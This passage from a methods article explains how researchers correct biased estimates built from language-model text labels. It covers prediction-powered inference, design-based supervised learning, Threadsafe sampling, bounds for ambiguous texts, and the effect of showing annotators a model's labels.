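Correcting with average error rates can also make a comparison worse. In the two forums with equal toxicity, the model's labels showed a false gap of nine points because it made more false alarms in forum B. A researcher who applied the average rates of 0.8 and 0.1 to both forums would divide that gap by their difference, 0.7, and report 13 points. *"You" Is Not Toxic* shows the same problem in news threads, where Claude Haiku 5.5's labels showed a false rise in toxicity at deeper levels. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased that rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Across 471 combinations of annotator, collection and result, the median 95% interval from this correction almost never contained the result based on human labels.

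Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem if the researcher corrects each forum separately. With 250 human labels per forum and the best weight for each, the estimated gap would be close to zero. Its 95% interval would extend about four points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out the nine-point gap.

### Design-based supervised learning

Many studies use regressions to relate labels to several characteristics at once, such as the forum, the date and the writer's age. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning, a four-step method for these regressions.

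1. Draw the texts that people will label, giving every text a known chance of selection above zero.
2. Train a small statistical model on these texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the forum. Make each prediction with a version that was not trained on that text.
3. Give every text a corrected label. For a text that people did not label, this is the prediction. For one that they did label, it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.
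4. Run the regression on the corrected labels.

Individual corrected labels can look strange. Suppose people label a random 5% of the comments, and the model predicts 0.47 for a toxic comment, whose correct label is 1. If the comment is in the sample, its corrected label is 0.47 + (1 − 0.47) / 0.05 = 11.07. Otherwise, it stays at 0.47. The average over all possible samples is 5% of 11.07 plus 95% of 0.47, which equals the correct label of 1. The prediction errors therefore cancel out on average, whether or not they follow a pattern.

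Egami and colleagues showed in a simulation why a correction is necessary. With 90% accurate labels, the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested design-based supervised learning on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using labels from GPT-3, a model from 2020. The regression related a bill's topic to its sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. Both the method and human labels alone gave valid confidence intervals, but the method's typical error was 14% smaller, and 31% smaller when the GPT-3 prompt included five examples.

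The gain was small when the model was poor. On a misinformation dataset, where the older model Flan-UL2 was 78% accurate, adding its labels to 100 human ones lowered the typical error in the estimated share from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about as much as 35 more human labels would have. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

Neither method is clearly better in general. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with realistic numbers of human labels and found a trade-off between bias and variance. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) cites this comparison as evidence that design-based supervised learning is often more precise, though the ranking varies by setting. The 2026 paper also extends the method to cases where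 the human labels contain mistakes. The researcher draws a second sample from the human-labelled texts, has those labels checked more carefully, and uses the checked labels to correct the ordinary human ones.

### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels on their 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. The remedies combine three choices:

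- **Which texts people label.** The researcher can choose them at random, choose those with the least confident model labels, or train a program to find likely errors.
- **How to use the human labels.** The researcher can use them alone, substitute them for the model's labels on those texts, or use them to correct the estimate.
- **Which model to use.** It can be a random one, GPT-4o, or whichever does best on the human-labelled sample. This choice does not arise if the researcher uses human labels alone.

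Using only 100 human labels and no model produced a false difference in about 10% of the cases where the full set of human labels showed none. Substituting human labels for some of the model's raised that rate to 30% to 38%, because replacing 100 labels out of several thousand leaves nearly all of the model's errors in place. Corrections brought the rate down to about the 5% that a significance test is meant to allow. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, achieved this with as few as 100 human labels.

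The corrections also missed real differences more often than simple substitution did, by up to 60 percentage points. The reason is easier to see in an example with two forums of 1,000 comments each, where 10% of the comments are toxic in one forum and 20% in the other. People label 50 comments from each, and the model has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in both.

| Labels used | Chance of missing the difference |
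|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 71% |
| 100 human labels and the model's, corrected with the best weights | 57% |
| 2,000 uncorrected model labels | 3% |

The uncorrected labels do best here only because the model's error rates happen to be the same in both forums. A correction protects against unequal error rates, but it makes the result depend on 100 human labels, which are too few to detect a ten-point gap reliably.

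In this example the correction beats human labels alone, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse on average. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any remedy that used a model. They therefore advise researchers to collect as many expert labels as they can.

That advice may not hold for very large collections. The tasks in the test had about 3,900 texts on average, and the human sample could be up to 70% of a collection. A model can add little when people have already labelled most of the texts. The test also used old models, and a small human sample makes it harder to estimate a good correction. Having people label 1,000 texts and stopping there may well be best for a collection of a few thousand, but a correction should add useful precision when there are a million texts and the model agrees well with people.

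### Threadsafe: choosing which comments people label

A random sample wastes human labels if most of the texts have little effect on the result. A researcher measuring whether toxicity rises deeper in a thread, for example, learns most from labels on comments whose depth is far from the average, and little from labels on comments that are almost certainly harmless. Yue and Vance use both facts in Threadsafe, the method they propose in *"You" Is Not Toxic*.

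1. Score every comment with the language model and some cheaper classifiers.
2. Have people label a small first sample, using a tenth of the budget.
3. Train a statistical model to predict the human labels from the scores and each comment's place in the conversation.
4. Spend the rest of the budget in four rounds, retraining the statistical model before each one. Select comments mainly in proportion to

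   influence on the result × √(p × (1 − p))

   where p is the predicted chance that people would call the comment toxic.
5. Estimate the result from the predictions and correct it with the human labels, dividing each correction by the comment's chance of selection.

For the depth trend, influence is proportional to a comment's distance from the average depth. A comment four levels from the average with a p of 0.5 gets a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A comment one level away with a p of 0.02 gets 1 × 0.14 = 0.14. The first is about 14 times as likely to go to the human raters. Part of each round is random, so a bad prediction cannot exclude a comment altogether.

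Yue and Vance simulated this on collections that people had already labelled in full, so they could check the estimates. For trends estimated with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, Threadsafe's intervals were typically 0.75 times as wide as those from design-based supervised learning with the same predictions. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of labels, the older method would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match Threadsafe. Threadsafe's intervals were also about half as wide as those from randomly chosen human labels alone, which suggests that model labels can help in large collections.

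Threadsafe's intervals were also more reliable. With 250 labels, its 95% intervals for trends contained the correct value in 95% of the simulations. Depending on the annotator, collection and result, intervals from *PPI++* contained the correct value in as few as 55%, and those from design-based supervised learning in as few as 79%. These failures occurred mostly for results that depend heavily on comments in small threads, which a small random sample rarely includes.

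On the news comments, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level, since the typical interval extended 0.54 points either way. Even 8,000 labels were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall of 0.12 points from no trend. Detecting a model's error in how much more often toxic comments receive toxic replies usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and sometimes 16,000 were not enough.

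Threadsafe requires the researcher to choose the main result before labelling starts, because the sample suits that result and may be inefficient for others. Human raters may also see more toxic comments than they would in a random sample, which Yue and Vance raise as an ethical concern.

### Bounds for texts without a single right label

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. If a text has two defensible labels, a correction adjusts the result towards whichever one the coders happened to choose. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting the range from the lowest to the highest defensible value instead.

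Nobody can check a million comments for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first guess and correct it with a human-reviewed random sample. For example, several models might agree that 12% of a large collection is toxic and disagree about another 5%, which gives a range from 12% to 17%. People then review 500 random comments, on which the models give the same range. The reviewers judge 8% to be clearly toxic and 6% to be ambiguous, so their own range is 8% to 14%. The researcher corrects each end separately:

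lowest share = 12% + (8% − 12%) = 8%

highest share = 17% + (14% − 17%) = 14%

Reviewers should call a text ambiguous whenever they cannot rule out a second reading, because overlooking an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, while wrongly calling a clear one ambiguous only makes it wider.

The lower bound on a regression coefficient comes from giving each ambiguous text whichever label lowers the coefficient, and the upper bound comes from doing the reverse. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches, to see which countries present climate change as a security issue. They reviewed 200 passages and found 24 ambiguous. One speech called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival", which sounds like a security threat, but the speech did not suggest that the Security Council should act. Design-based supervised learning gave fairly narrow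 intervals for the differences between countries. The bounds were so much wider that choosing different defensible labels could reverse the direction of a difference.

Coders would produce results at the ends of the range only if they resolved ambiguous passages in opposite ways for different groups of countries, which is unlikely if they follow a consistent reading. A wide range is therefore more a reason to clarify the codebook and relabel the texts than evidence that the original finding is wrong.

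### Why people must not see the model's labels

A correction works only if the human labels are independent of the model's. Showing people the model's label and asking them to fix mistakes can compromise that independence, though it seems faster. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of showing people a model's labels with 350 annotators, who made about 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, crowd workers used a codebook of 20 themes to label 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

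Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the extra time may have gone into a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked their understanding.

Workers chose GPT-4's labels much more often when the form suggested them. The majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

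Letting annotators see a model's suggestions makes the model look much better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The assisted labels would also change a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Independent annotators found people deciding about vaccination on the basis of data in 4 excerpts, while assisted annotators found them in 19. This moved the theme from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second most common.

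Schroeder and colleagues do not show that the assisted labels were worse. Without help, workers agreed only weakly to moderately on these themes, and GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have included a theme they had missed. Experts might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But even if some of the changes were improvements, the assisted labels could not serve as an independent check on GPT-4.

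In the example with 500 comments, the model made 55 errors. If people saw the model's labels and accepted half of those errors, they would call 13.5% of the comments toxic instead of 10%, and the corrected estimate would also be 13.5%. The basic correction's standard error would fall from 1.45 to about 1.04 points because people and the model would agree more often. The 95% interval would run from about 11.5% to 15.5% and exclude the right answer.

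If a researcher uses the same human-labelled texts to improve the prompt and to correct the result, the model will probably do better on those texts than on the rest, so the correction will be too small. Using one sample for the prompt and another for the correction avoids this.

### What to report

Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to document every model and prompt they tried, and Nakamura and colleagues ask for the codebook and the agreement on a random sample. Together with the requirements of the corrections, this suggests reporting:

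- the codebook, the exact model version and prompt, and any other models and prompts the researcher tried
- how the researcher selected the texts for human labelling, with each text's chance of selection, and whether any of them also served to develop the prompt
- how many people labelled each text, how well they agreed, and whether they saw the model's labels
- the table of human against model labels, separately for each group in a comparison
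- the result from the model's labels alone, from the human labels alone and from the correction, with confidence intervals
- the share of ambiguous texts, and the range of results if they could reasonably go either way
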